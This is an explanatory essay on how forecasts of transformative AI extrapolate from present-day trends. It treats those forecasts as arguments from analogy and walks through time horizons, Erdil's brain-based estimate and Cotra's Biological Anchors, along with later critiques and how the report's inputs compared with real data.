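# Forecasting Transformative AI from Present-Day Evidence When the Future May Not Resemble the Present

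## What a forecast from present-day AI assumes about the future

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Most forecasts of when it will arrive start from things people can measure today, such as test scores, the length of the tasks AI systems can finish, the computing power used to build them, and the money companies spend on AI. The forecaster finds a pattern in these measurements and projects it into the future. Philosophers of science call this extrapolation, which means applying a pattern from observed cases to unobserved ones. Biologists extrapolate when they infer from rats to humans, and economists do when they infer from a pilot scheme to a whole country.

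Extrapolation works when new cases resemble old ones in the respects that matter. Forecasts of transformative AI predict a world very unlike the present one, so conditions that held throughout the data may stop holding before the predicted date. Such a forecast can still be good, but it contains claims about the future that can't be settled by measuring present-day AI. Anyone who wants to judge the forecast has to identify those claims first.

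### The terms

Forecasters disagree about how much AI must do to count as "transformative". In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) defined it as AI that brings about "a new, qualitatively different future", such as systems that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Other thresholds give very different dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and human researchers checked, cites a survey of AI researchers. The median date in that survey was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that gap could be real, since employers have to adopt a machine after somebody builds it, but 69 years seems too long for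 adoption alone. Karnofsky saw a similar gap in a 2017 survey and concluded that the respondents weren't thinking very hard.

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. In 2021, Karnofsky gave transformative AI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100, leaving roughly a third for later or never. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts by several methods have since moved earlier. A trend model is a forecast that assumes a measured pattern will continue in a stated form, such as a straight line or a steady doubling. For example, one could project world population growth forward to estimate the year the population will pass ten billion.

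Trend models of AI often use three measured quantities. One is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. If programmers need about an hour for each of a set of tasks, and a system completes half of them, its 50% time horizon is about an hour, even if the system itself takes four minutes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known series of time horizons, with doubling times (how long the quantity takes to double) of months rather than years.

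Effective compute is the computation used to train a system, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company uses four times as much computation as last year, and its algorithms need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, statistically combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, into a single score for each model. Unlike raw scores, the ECI can compare two models that have no benchmarks in common, as long as each shares some with a third model.

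### The argument, step by step

Stripped down, a forecast from any of these quantities looks like this.

1. A quantity has grown in a known way up to now.
2. It will go on growing in that way. *(Rests on resemblance.)*
3. A given value of it will mean in the future what it means now. *(Rests on resemblance.)*
4. When it reaches a certain level, transformative AI follows. *(Rests on resemblance.)*
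5. So transformative AI arrives at about date T.

For a quantity that doubles at a steady rate, the last step is a line of arithmetic. Call today's date t, today's value Q, the level required L and the doubling time d. Then

T = t + d × log₂(L / Q)

where the logarithm counts the doublings still to go. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best system has a time horizon of 8 hours, that the horizon doubles every 6 months, and that transformative AI needs a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours. The ratio is 250, which is very nearly 8 doublings, so T is 4 years away.

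A small error in any of the marked steps would change the forecast. If the doubling time is 12 months (step 2), the wait becomes 8 years. If the test tasks are so tidy that a measured horizon of 8 hours corresponds to only one hour on real work (step 3), and that ratio stays fixed, three more doublings are needed and T moves back by 18 months. If the level required is ten working years instead of one (step 4), the wait is a bit over five and a half years. The wait could also be shorter than forecast. Research feedback, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, might make each doubling take 10% less time than the one before, in which case the same 8 doublings would take less than three years.

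Step 1 is the only premise that the data can establish, and even there several curves may fit the same points and diverge later. Step 2 assumes that the past rate of growth will continue. Step 3 assumes that the relation between a measurement and the thing people care about will stay the same. Step 4 is more unusual than either because there is no earlier transformative AI to learn from. The usual argument for it is that a person who can complete a year-long project unaided can do research or run a business, so a machine with the same score could too. This inference also relies on resemblance, in this case between people and machines, and it can fail even if the trend continues unchanged.

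Forecasters have often run these steps together. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named two conditions for a technological transformation of humanity, that present trends continue and that superintelligence is technically feasible. He thought both were likely but not guaranteed. They correspond roughly to step 2 and part of step 4, but neither covers step 3. The paper also gives an older example of what can go wrong at step 3. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams based a law of accelerating technological progress on the doubling rate of coal extraction, and he later extended the law to thought. He expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Even if all his coal figures were correct, he still needed a reason to connect coal extraction to thought.

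### What kind of argument this is

The marked steps are arguments from analogy. In such an argument, one system (the source) has some feature, and another (the target) resembles it in known respects, so the target probably has the feature too. In step 2, the source is the AI progress recorded so far, and the target is AI progress between now and T.

In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse developed a way to analyse such arguments, using terms that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) traces back to John Maynard Keynes. Her standard example, described in the encyclopedia's *Models in Science*, compares the molecules of a gas to billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of properties the two are known to share, such as mass. The negative analogy consists of known differences, such as colour, which billiard balls have and molecules don't. The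 neutral analogy consists of questions that were still open for physicists, such as whether molecules and balls present the same cross section when they collide.

Sorting the present and future of AI in this way puts nearly everything in the neutral analogy. The laws of physics will be the same, and one known difference is that AI systems are likely to do more of the work of AI research than they did when most of the data was collected. But nobody knows yet whether investors will keep paying, whether the next algorithmic idea will be as good as the last, or whether tests will still track useful work. A bare trend model treats all of this as positive analogy by default. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls the general policy "simple induction", as Sean Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*. The policy permits an extrapolation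 unless somebody knows of a reason against it. Trott points out that this perversely makes an extrapolation easier to justify the less anyone knows about the target.

Not every difference between present-day and future AI weakens a forecast. Similarities and differences matter only if they bear on the conclusion, as two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show. "Has the same colour as", among swans, obeys the same formal rules as "is congruent with", among line segments, but the fact that swans of one colour gather in groups is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so. In the second example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which lends some support to the idea of life on Mars. But Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, which made it less like Antarctica and more likely to have life, so the cold the two places share counts against the conclusion.

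Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* quotes Hesse's own causal test, which holds that an analogy is weak or invalid when the known differences "tend causally to prevent" the feature being inferred. Disanalogy is a useful word for a difference that matters to the conclusion being drawn. A shortage of electricity would directly affect a forecast of total computing power, but a change in which company leads the field would hardly affect it. The same fact can matter to one conclusion and not to another. For example, a court ruling that keeps copyrighted books out of training data might slow the growth of test scores without changing the number of chips.

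To pick the disanalogies out of an endless list of differences, the philosopher Paul Bartha, whose account the encyclopedia also describes, would first explain why the feature held in the source. Whatever that explanation uses is critical, and the next step is to check whether any critical item is known to be missing in the target. Applied to a trend in AI, this means explaining the growth before projecting it. If time horizons rose because companies multiplied their spending on training, then future spending is one of the few things critical to the forecast.

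The procedure is only as reliable as the explanation it starts from. Because heat flows from hot regions to cold much as a fluid would, physicists inferred that it is also conserved, as a fluid is. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that it isn't. Norton argues that analogies like this one look strong until further facts are known, so a warning to beware of weak analogies wouldn't have helped. He thinks no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones, and that telling them apart requires finding particular facts about the two systems.

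### The extrapolator's circle

The difficulty with a future target is finding those facts. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. An investigator uses a model, meaning a stand-in such as a laboratory rat, because the target is hard to study directly. To trust the model, the investigator must know that it works like the target in the ways that matter, but anyone who knew that much about the target would not need the model. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives the problem in its simplest form. Suppose X causes Y in one population through an intermediate step Z, and the question is whether X also causes Y in another. Checking that X leads to Z and Z leads to Y in the second population would answer the question directly, making the original finding redundant.

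Steel's solution, which he calls comparative process tracing, is to compare mechanisms at only a few well-chosen stages. The investigator works out the causal chain in the model, identifies the stages where model and target are most likely to differ in ways that affect the result, and examines the target at those stages. The best stage to examine is a bottleneck late in the chain, through which any influence on the outcome has to pass. If changes in the cause show up at the bottleneck in the target, any upstream differences did not block them, so the investigator does not need to examine every link.

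His main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould. It caused cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer than others, but many of them also carried hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer by itself, and nobody could ethically feed them aflatoxin to find out. So toxicologists compared how the three species break the poison down. The early phase of metabolism ran much the same in all of them. In the later phase, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. That made the rat the better guide to humans, and the toxicologists had reached the conclusion without tracing the whole human process from end to end. (Khosrowi notes that one critic, Julian Reiss, doubts that they really escaped the circle even here.)

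Where might a forecaster of AI look for differences? Khosrowi separates them by depth, and his scheme transfers well. Take a case in which the effect on Y of one more unit of X is

b + g × W

where W is some background condition, b is the effect that X would have without it, and g says how strongly W changes that effect. His example is smaller school classes (X), pupils' results (Y) and the quality of teachers (W). For AI, let X be training computation, Y capability and W the supply of good data. The shallowest difference is a change in W: data gets scarcer. A forecaster can correct for that, provided g stays put. But g may change as well, if new training methods make systems less dependent on data. Deeper still, the causal diagram may gain an arrow it never had, as when capable systems start to design their successors and capability feeds back into its own growth. Correcting for W while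 taking the rest for granted is what most adjusted forecasts amount to, and Khosrowi's term for assuming similarity at the deeper levels without evidence is "extrapolation based on hope".

Comparative process tracing is of limited help to forecasters because it needs some part of the process to have already occurred in the target. In the aflatoxin case, humans had already been exposed and had already developed cancers, and the task was to connect the two. Khosrowi contrasts this with prediction, where neither cause nor effect has occurred yet. Suppose a charity finds that free insecticide-treated bed nets cut malaria in one region and wants to know whether they will in another, where people may use them for fishing. If nobody in the new region has ever received a net, there is no data on how people there use them. A trial there would answer the question, but only by measuring the effect directly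 instead of predicting it.

Researchers can visit the new region in Khosrowi's bed-net example, but the target of an AI forecast doesn't exist yet. Some of Khosrowi's suggestions still have a counterpart in AI forecasting. One is to test part of the causal chain in isolation, for example by trying the insecticide on mosquitoes from the new region. Forecasters can similarly test today's systems on separate pieces of AI research. Another is to ask people in the region what they would do, and forecasters can ask laboratory staff how much of their work they already hand over to AI. Sarma and colleagues single out the automation of AI research inside companies as the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains in capability. This automation is close to being one of Steel's late stages, because research feedback has to pass through it, and it is partly observable now. Such evidence supports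 a conclusion about the direction of change. Khosrowi is clear that people's reports rarely establish the size of an effect, and that people misjudge their own future behaviour.

### Water, epidemics and climate

An unfamiliar future may still be foreseeable. Karnofsky's essay gives several examples in which a trend in an underlying quantity made it possible to predict a change before it was visible. Water at 150° Fahrenheit has no bubbles, but an observer who knows that it was at 70° a while ago and is still heating can predict that it will boil at 212°. In January 2020 there were few cases of COVID-19 and no overflowing hospitals, but fast exponential growth in cases was enough for some people to foresee an emergency. Climate scientists expect more warming than anyone would infer from the temperature record of the past few decades, because they first project greenhouse gas emissions and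 then calculate the temperature from those.

These examples show that a forecast can be right even when nothing like what it predicts seems to be under way. But all three involve a known mechanism, and all but climate have a known threshold. AI may lack both. People know from long experience how heat affects water and at what temperature it boils, including that the boiling point falls to about 203°F a mile above sea level. The epidemic spread by contagion, which was familiar from earlier epidemics, and a hospital's beds can be counted. The physics of warming is also well understood, but no single temperature separates the old climate from the new one, so forecasts of the consequences are less exact.

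A trend model fitted to the temperature of water in an open kettle between 70°F and 150°F would predict well up to 212°F and then fail, because water stops getting hotter once it boils. The boiling point has to come from other knowledge about water, since those readings don't show it.

Forecasters have to argue for the point at which a trend in AI would make transformative AI likely. Karnofsky hopes to find regular trends in underlying factors, such as the size and cost of AI models, "and then argue" that transformative AI becomes likely once they reach a certain point. One approach, Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors, takes its thresholds from comparisons with living brains. Karnofsky's more general reason for confidence is that human brains are numerous and need no rare materials, so it should be possible to reproduce the key parts of what they do. This supports the claim that some threshold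 exists, but it doesn't indicate where the threshold lies on a chart of test scores.

It is also unclear in what order AI will gain abilities. Computers beat the best human chess players years before they could reliably tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, whereas children learn to tell cats from dogs first. Karnofsky describes two other possible orders. AI might match insects, then mice, then monkeys, then people, in which case it might not reach the level of a nine-year-old's science exam until the very end. Or it might do whatever a human can do in one second, then whatever a human can do in ten. The time horizon now measures something close to this second progression, which he listed in 2021 as one that could make forecasting confusing.

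Some forecasters have thought that the mechanism behind AI progress doesn't matter. Fisher and Severini report that in 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge held that the process leading to a technological singularity (a point beyond which machine intelligence transforms human life) could not yet be predicted, and that this was "not important" to whether it would come. He may be right about whether it will come, but the mechanism matters a great deal for predicting when. Without knowing it, forecasters can't tell which changes in the world would speed the trend up or break it.

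### Why years are the wrong measure of distance

A two-year forecast is often safer than a thirty-year one, but a long forecast can also be reliable if the processes it depends on stay much the same. In another of Karnofsky's examples, astronomers can say roughly when the sun will burn out, billions of years from now, because the processes inside it will keep working as they do now for nearly all of that time.

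The opposite extreme is a village in Malaysia that Steel discusses and whose story Trott quotes. A government irrigation scheme let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first nearly everyone gained. Then landowners found that double-cropping required a quick harvest and that hired machines were faster than workers. Wages fell for the poorest villagers. Rich farmers no longer needed the feasts and bonuses they had used to secure these villagers' labour, and the mutual dependence between the two groups broke down. Even a perfect understanding of the village before the scheme would soon have been out of date. Steel argues that an intervention can change the conditions under which a generalisation held. AI that takes over part of AI research would be this kind of intervention in the process that produces AI.

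David Hume said that evidence from analogy weakens in proportion to the differences between the cases. If we count only relevant differences, we can better measure distance by how many of the conditions behind the trend will have changed by date T, and by how much.

The formula for T also shows that a faster trend brings the forecast date closer without making conditions at that date any more like today's. In the invented example, the forecast spans 8 doublings, from systems that finish a day's work to systems that finish a year's. If the doubling time falls from 6 months to 3, T moves from 4 years away to 2, but the forecast still spans 8 doublings. The systems at the end differ from today's by as much as before, the trend must hold over the same range beyond the data, and there is no more evidence that a high score would lead to a transformed world.

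The number of years a forecast covers does matter, because wars, recessions and changes of government happen independently of the AI trend, and a two-year forecast is exposed to fewer of them than a ten-year one. But changes that AI progress itself causes, such as research feedback, depend on the number of doublings, so a short timeline fits them into less time. A forecast that transformative AI is two years off is therefore, for the purpose of judging its reliability, a forecast about the far future. It needs as much support for steps 2, 3 and 4 as one that predicts the same AI progress over decades.

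## Choosing what to project forward: capabilities, resources or past technologies

Forecasters have put three kinds of quantity into the formula for T. Some project what AI systems can do. Others project the resources that go into AI, mainly computation, and separately estimate how much transformative AI would require. A third group sets aside the details of AI and looks at how often people have achieved comparable things.

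Each choice depends on a different assumption about how the future will resemble what has already been observed. A forecaster who projects capabilities assumes that future systems will improve at the kinds of task present systems have begun to do, and that those are the tasks that matter. One who projects resources assumes that more computation will keep improving AI's abilities at something like a known rate. One who uses past technologies assumes that AI is comparable to the technologies she chooses as cases.

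### Projecting what AI systems can do

In 2021, Karnofsky considered charting AI capabilities over time and projecting when they would reach the level of transformative AI, but he couldn't find a measure of capability that experts wouldn't fiercely dispute. The chart would be easy to draw if systems had passed a fourth-grade science exam one year, a fifth-grade exam the next, and so on up to prize-winning research. Researchers he knew disagreed about whether the same new result was huge or minor. Those who expected transformative AI soon pointed out that machines could see about as well as people and beat them at nearly every strategy game. Those who expected it later replied that these machines needed far more data than a person does and couldn't apply what they had learned in slightly different settings.

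The ECI and the time horizon give him part of what he wanted. People who disagree about what a new model means can now agree on its score and on how fast scores have been rising. METR used the ECI this way in an investigation of the AI company Anthropic, published in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities there were advancing at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. In 2021 nobody had a scale for stating such a finding. Outsiders can only partly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

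The ECI still lacks a horizontal line that would mark transformative AI, while time horizons are at least measured in units that mean something outside the test. How to measure capability also remains in dispute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) lists a November change to the statistical model behind the ECI. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that projections of both measures badly overstate how long a real research task AI can finish. He points to OpenAI's data on its own internal work, where the 80% time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend implied.

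Even if forecasters agreed on the axis, they would still have to decide which tasks belong on it, and capability forecasters have a poor record of doing so. Ege Erdil, in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), argues that they repeatedly mistake a better and cheaper version of the AI of their own day for the future of AI.

In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne tried to estimate which jobs computers could take over. They reasoned that a computer's abilities depend on a programmer being able to write rules for every contingency. Within a decade, deep learning had produced systems that do many tasks without anybody understanding the computation inside them. Between 2012 and 2019 the leading systems learned from labelled examples and were good at predicting labels for new ones. *Prediction Machines* therefore argued that AI would make prediction cheap, and advised readers to look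 for places where this would matter. Systems that write and draw came afterwards. Erdil also reproduces a table of what AI could and couldn't do, published by the AI researcher Andrew Ng in 2016. It has no entry for answering questions, reading comprehension, making images, programming or mathematics, which were the abilities people talked about most by 2025.

His most detailed case is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the arithmetic roughly as follows. Language models could affect 20% of tasks in the United States, weighted by wages, and automation would pay for itself in 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. AI cuts the labour cost of each of these tasks by 30%. Labour is about half of the total cost, so the total falls by 15%, and productivity rises by 1/0.85 − 1, or 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6%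 by 17.6% gives 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure.

The multiplication is correct, but the 20% came from a study of 2023 language models and the 23% from a study of computer vision systems. Acemoglu applied both to a ten-year period. If the share of affected tasks rose to 60% and everything else stayed the same, the answer would be 2.4%. Erdil calls the original a reasonable estimate for "LLMs, but better", though he thinks nobody should expect AI in ten years to fit that description.

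Erdil's examples weaken a forecast based on time horizons less than it may seem. Most of them are mistakes about which tasks AI would take on, while a time horizon measures progress on tasks that AI has already taken on. He grants that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for predicting the rate of progress where systems have at least minimal competence. He also picked his examples with hindsight, and they all err in the same direction. A fair test would also count the capability forecasts that turned out well.

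If transformative AI needs an ability on which present systems score close to zero, forecasters have no trend to project for it. Erdil's examples in early 2025 were robotics and remote office work, where a straight line through the low scores of the time might have put success decades or even centuries away. Benchmark scores seldom rise in straight lines, so such a forecast is nearly worthless. A forecaster who uses capabilities should therefore list what transformative AI would have to do, by her own definition, and mark every item that today's systems can barely do at all, because her trend doesn't cover those items.

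### Reasoning from the difficulty of the task

Erdil recommends starting from the human brain for the marked items, because it is a physical system that can already do them. He lists four things that should be enough to build a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting the connections between many simple units) for any mental task a person can do.

1. Enough computing speed to run it. Estimates for the brain come to about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.
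2. Enough computation to train it. A person of 30 has lived for about a billion seconds, so this comes to 10²⁴ FLOP.
3. A learning algorithm as good as the brain's.
4. As much data as a person takes in while growing up.

Erdil says developers already have the first, second and fourth for most tasks, so they must be missing the algorithm. The size of the human genome implies that the algorithm takes up far less than 100 megabytes. Thermodynamics limits how much useful computation evolution could have performed, which implies that a search of the same general kind would find the algorithm using less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

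Erdil then turns this into a probability by assuming that the search is equally likely to succeed in each tenfold step between the compute already used and 10⁴⁵ FLOP. People have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP on AI in total, and he expects that total to grow about a thousandfold by 2030. Starting from 10³⁰, there are 15 steps, and the growth to 2030 covers 3 of them, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, leaving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks this estimate is low because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more compute for training.

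Erdil's estimate hardly depends on his vaguest input, the amount of compute people have already spent. If they have spent only 10²⁶ FLOP, there are 19 steps to go and the chance is 16% instead of 20%. The estimate depends much more on the ceiling and on the even spread beneath it. If 10³⁸ FLOP would be enough, the chance by 2030 is 3/8, or 38%, before any discount. There is no evidence for the even spread, which Erdil adopts because he has no good way of narrowing the range.

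The method also relies on extrapolation, because the thousandfold growth by 2030 is a projected trend in resources. Its record is mixed as well. Erdil cites the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who in 1999 predicted human-level AI for 2029, based on an estimate of the brain's computing power and the falling price of computation. That date is still ahead. The roboticist Hans Moravec reasoned similarly in 1988 and expected machines of human ability between 2010 and 2020, but they didn't come. Erdil gives examples of forecasters who extrapolated from capabilities and were too cautious, but forecasts that start from the brain can be too bold, as Moravec's was.

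The approach is more useful for predicting the order in which abilities arrive. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to perfect sight and movement but very little time to perfect scientific reasoning. People are therefore probably inefficient at science, and AI should match them at it more easily than at handling objects. A 2023 study of language models found that tasks requiring scientific skill were less exposed to automation. Erdil expects the opposite in the long run, and this disagreement can be tested as AI develops.

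### Biological Anchors, step by step

The most thorough forecast from resources also starts with the brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a long draft report known as Biological Anchors, or Bio Anchors. According to Karnofsky's summary in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Cotra asked when somebody will be able to afford to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks that people do. To answer this, she had to estimate how much computation the training would take and when that much would be affordable.

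Ajeya Cotra used six comparisons from biology, called anchors, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* describes how each anchor leads to an estimate.

| Anchor | What it starts from | How it leads to a training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a human brain during childhood | Training costs about as much |
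| Short-horizon neural network | Computation the brain uses as it runs, plus an allowance for less efficient software | Each training example needs very little computation, as with predicting text |
| Medium-horizon neural network | The same | Each example needs substantially more |
| Long-horizon neural network | The same | Each example needs more again |
| Genome | Information in the human genome, which sets the number of adjustable values in the model | Each example is long |
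| Evolution | Computation in all animals from the first neurons to humans | Training costs about as much |

The three neural network anchors contribute most to the result, and a calculation with round numbers shows how far apart they are. Karnofsky says Cotra assumed a model about ten times the size of a human brain, which on Erdil's figure for the brain uses 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of thinking. Experiments on smaller models indicate how many examples a model of a given size needs. Suppose this one needs ten trillion (10¹³). If one second of thinking is enough to try the task and see the result, training takes 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ × 1 = 10²⁹ FLOP. If each try takes an hour, training takes 3,600 times as much, about 4 × 10³² FLOP, and if each takes a month, it takes about 3 × 10³⁵. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and the lifetime anchor is only 10²⁴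 on Erdil's figures.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on how long a try has to be, and Karnofsky reports that the technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis. Writing a scientific paper takes months. But a model that has learned to add a good next sentence to an unfinished essay can write a whole essay by repeating that step, without being trained on complete essays. If research also breaks down into short steps, the low end of the range applies.

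Cotra gave each of the six anchors a weight and merged them into a single probability distribution. She adjusted the result slightly because the lifetime anchor put a good deal of probability on amounts of compute that training runs had already used. The merged distribution gives appreciable probability to everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

Next she projected what developers could afford, using three trends. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years for 50 years. Better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. The largest sum spent on training one model would rise, eventually past a trillion dollars. The chance that transformative training is affordable in a given year is the share of the distribution that lies below the amount developers could afford that year. Karnofsky gives the results as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.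 Other summaries put the median at 2052 or 2053.

A simplified version shows how the parts interact. Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that training an oversized brain on tasks lasting days, weeks or months would cost something like a million trillion dollars. If a developer will eventually pay one trillion, the cost has to fall by a factor of a million. With prices halving every 2.5 years, a dollar buys 1.32 times as much computation each year. If algorithms improve 1.3 times a year, which is close to what Cotra assumed, the combined gain is 1.72 times a year, and the wait is

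log(1,000,000) / log(1.72) ≈ 26 years

which ends in 2047. The real model mixes in cheaper and dearer cases and lets spending grow gradually, so the sketch doesn't reproduce her median. It is useful for seeing how far a mistake in one input moves the date.

### Whether the brain is the right place to start

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be fatal to humanity, rejected the whole approach in 2021. He argued that evolution found intelligence by blind trial and error, whereas human researchers design and test their ideas, so the amount of computation evolution used is no guide to the amount researchers will need. Likewise, an engineer can't work out how many prototypes an aeroplane will take from the number of generations in which birds evolved flight. Yudkowsky made the same complaint about the anchors based on a single brain. Cotra estimated the number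 of adjustable values and training examples for a neural network in the style of 2020, but the first system to reach human level might not have either.

According to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, Cotra believed that reasonable guesses about the parts would add up to a reasonable guess about the whole, even when nobody understood the whole. This often works because the errors partly cancel. If an estimate is the product of five numbers, each likely to be wrong by a factor of two, the product is typically wrong by a factor of four or five. Yudkowsky replies that this works only if each guess has some connection with the truth, because a single meaningless number makes the product meaningless.

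Karnofsky conceded much of this but still defended the report. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he agrees that Cotra's model "acts as if" developers will reach transformative AI by brute trial and error, and that they almost certainly won't. He also agrees that it treats computation as the only obstacle, and that a breakthrough could bring the date far forward. He therefore uses the model to bound the date, whereas a climate model includes every major factor and produces a best guess at a particular temperature. Once the brute-force route is affordable, developers will probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one, so a long wait after that point would be surprising.

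He gives the ranges of probability that he can respect in somebody else's forecast. For 2036, he can't see a case for less than 10% or more than 50%. For 2060, his own estimate is 50%, but he can sympathise with anything from 25% to 75%, and for 2100 with anything from a third to 90%.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, immediately objected to the upper limit on 2036. He said he would be mildly surprised if AI hadn't brought humanity to a point of no return by then. Karnofsky was doubtful because every scenario in which transformative AI arrives by 2036 needs several uncertain things to go right. Kokotajlo replied that the scenarios in which it doesn't arrive also depend on several things, because three approaches would all have to fail: generalising from easier tasks, splitting hard tasks into short ones, and finding a more efficient method. Karnofsky answered that people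 could have listed many possible routes in 1970 or 1990 too. Kokotajlo thought several of the routes had since become plausible, partly because networks were approaching the size of a brain.

An upper bound also holds only if the brute-force route would work. In an April 2022 review of the report, Jennifer Lin gave reasons to doubt that the architectures of the time would reach human-level intelligence at any size. If they wouldn't, the cost of training an enormous one is not an upper bound. The evolution anchor is also uncertain, though it looks safer because evolution did produce intelligence. Rerunning evolution on a computer requires a space of possible designs that contains an intelligent one and is small enough to search, and Lin pointed out that nobody knows how to specify such a space. A reader who discussed the review with her guessed that she put the possibility she raised at about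 50% and Cotra put it at about 10%, and said he would be generous to give it 5%. Their disagreement came from different hunches about how special the brain is rather than from any measurement.

Lin's objection weakens each time larger models of the existing kind acquire abilities that sceptics had thought out of their reach. Yudkowsky's objection is that no one can say how much computation would be enough, even if more of it helps, and progress short of transformative AI can't settle that.

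*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report* criticises the report's treatment of uncertainty rather than its anchors. Cotra used a wide distribution for the computation required but single numbers for prices, algorithms and spending. The published distribution therefore omitted uncertainty about those three and was too narrow. The comment also finds the price forecast too optimistic. Prices had halved about every three and a half years during the previous decade, and the comment puts the probability that the hardware milestones will arrive later than Cotra projected at about 80%. A reader replied that a wider distribution would be wider at both ends, so the criticism should also raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030.

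### How the inputs turned out

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's forecasts with real figures from the five years that followed, using a report card that John Crox compiled in 2025 from Epoch AI's data. Alexander, who had earlier explained the method for general readers in *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work*, credits the report with getting a great deal right. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. Progress since 2020 has indeed come largely from more computation.

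She badly underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting about 30% a year. The figure in the report card is 200%, meaning that each year's methods need a third of the computation that the previous year's did. She also didn't account for companies extending their training runs. According to Epoch's data, physical computation for the largest models grew by a factor of 3.6 a year and algorithms improved by a factor of 3, so effective compute grew by a factor of between ten and eleven a year.

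Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on her estimate of algorithmic progress. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. She then lowered this rate because researchers had been working directly on such narrow tests but could not yet work directly on a transformative model, so she expected slower progress towards one. That seemed reasonable, but according to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold depending on whether the task is easy or hard for the systems of the time. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and most of the possible savings had already been made, while much more remained to be gained at the frontier.

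So she looked for and found a relevant difference between the old image test and the frontier, but she missed a larger one that pointed the other way.

The simplified calculation shows what such an error does to a date.

| Inputs | Wait from 2021 | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| As before: prices halve every 2.5 years, algorithms improve 1.3 times a year, one trillion dollars | 26 years | 2047 |
| Prices halve every 3.5 years | 30 years | 2051 |
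| Spending stops at 100 billion dollars | 30 years | 2051 |
| Algorithms improve 3 times a year | 10 years | 2031 |

The slower price trend that critics preferred adds four years, as does a tenfold cut in the budget. The correction for algorithms subtracts nearly sixteen. These shifts come from the sketch, not a rerun of Cotra's model, but they show why one bad input could outweigh several good ones.

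Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had meanwhile extended Cotra's model to include research feedback, which Alexander says moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Davidson's version inherited the low growth rate. *Takeoff speeds update* puts the growth of effective compute in his model at about 2.5 times a year, against a measured rate of about 12. A tenfold gain therefore takes two and a half years in the model but eleven months at the measured rate. A comparison with Epoch's figures suggests that algorithms explain a little over half of the shortfall, on a logarithmic scale, and physical computation explains the rest. Alexander is therefore right to emphasize algorithms, though physical computation also grew faster than the model assumed.

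Alexander calls the conclusion about twenty years too late, but transformative AI hasn't arrived, so he is judging it against current forecasts, which he says range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra has also moved her forecast earlier. She brought her median forward to 2040 in 2022, and in November 2026, by then at METR, she said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, Mother Jones reports. The inputs have proved wrong when checked against data, but so far the date has been contradicted only by later opinions, which could also be wrong.

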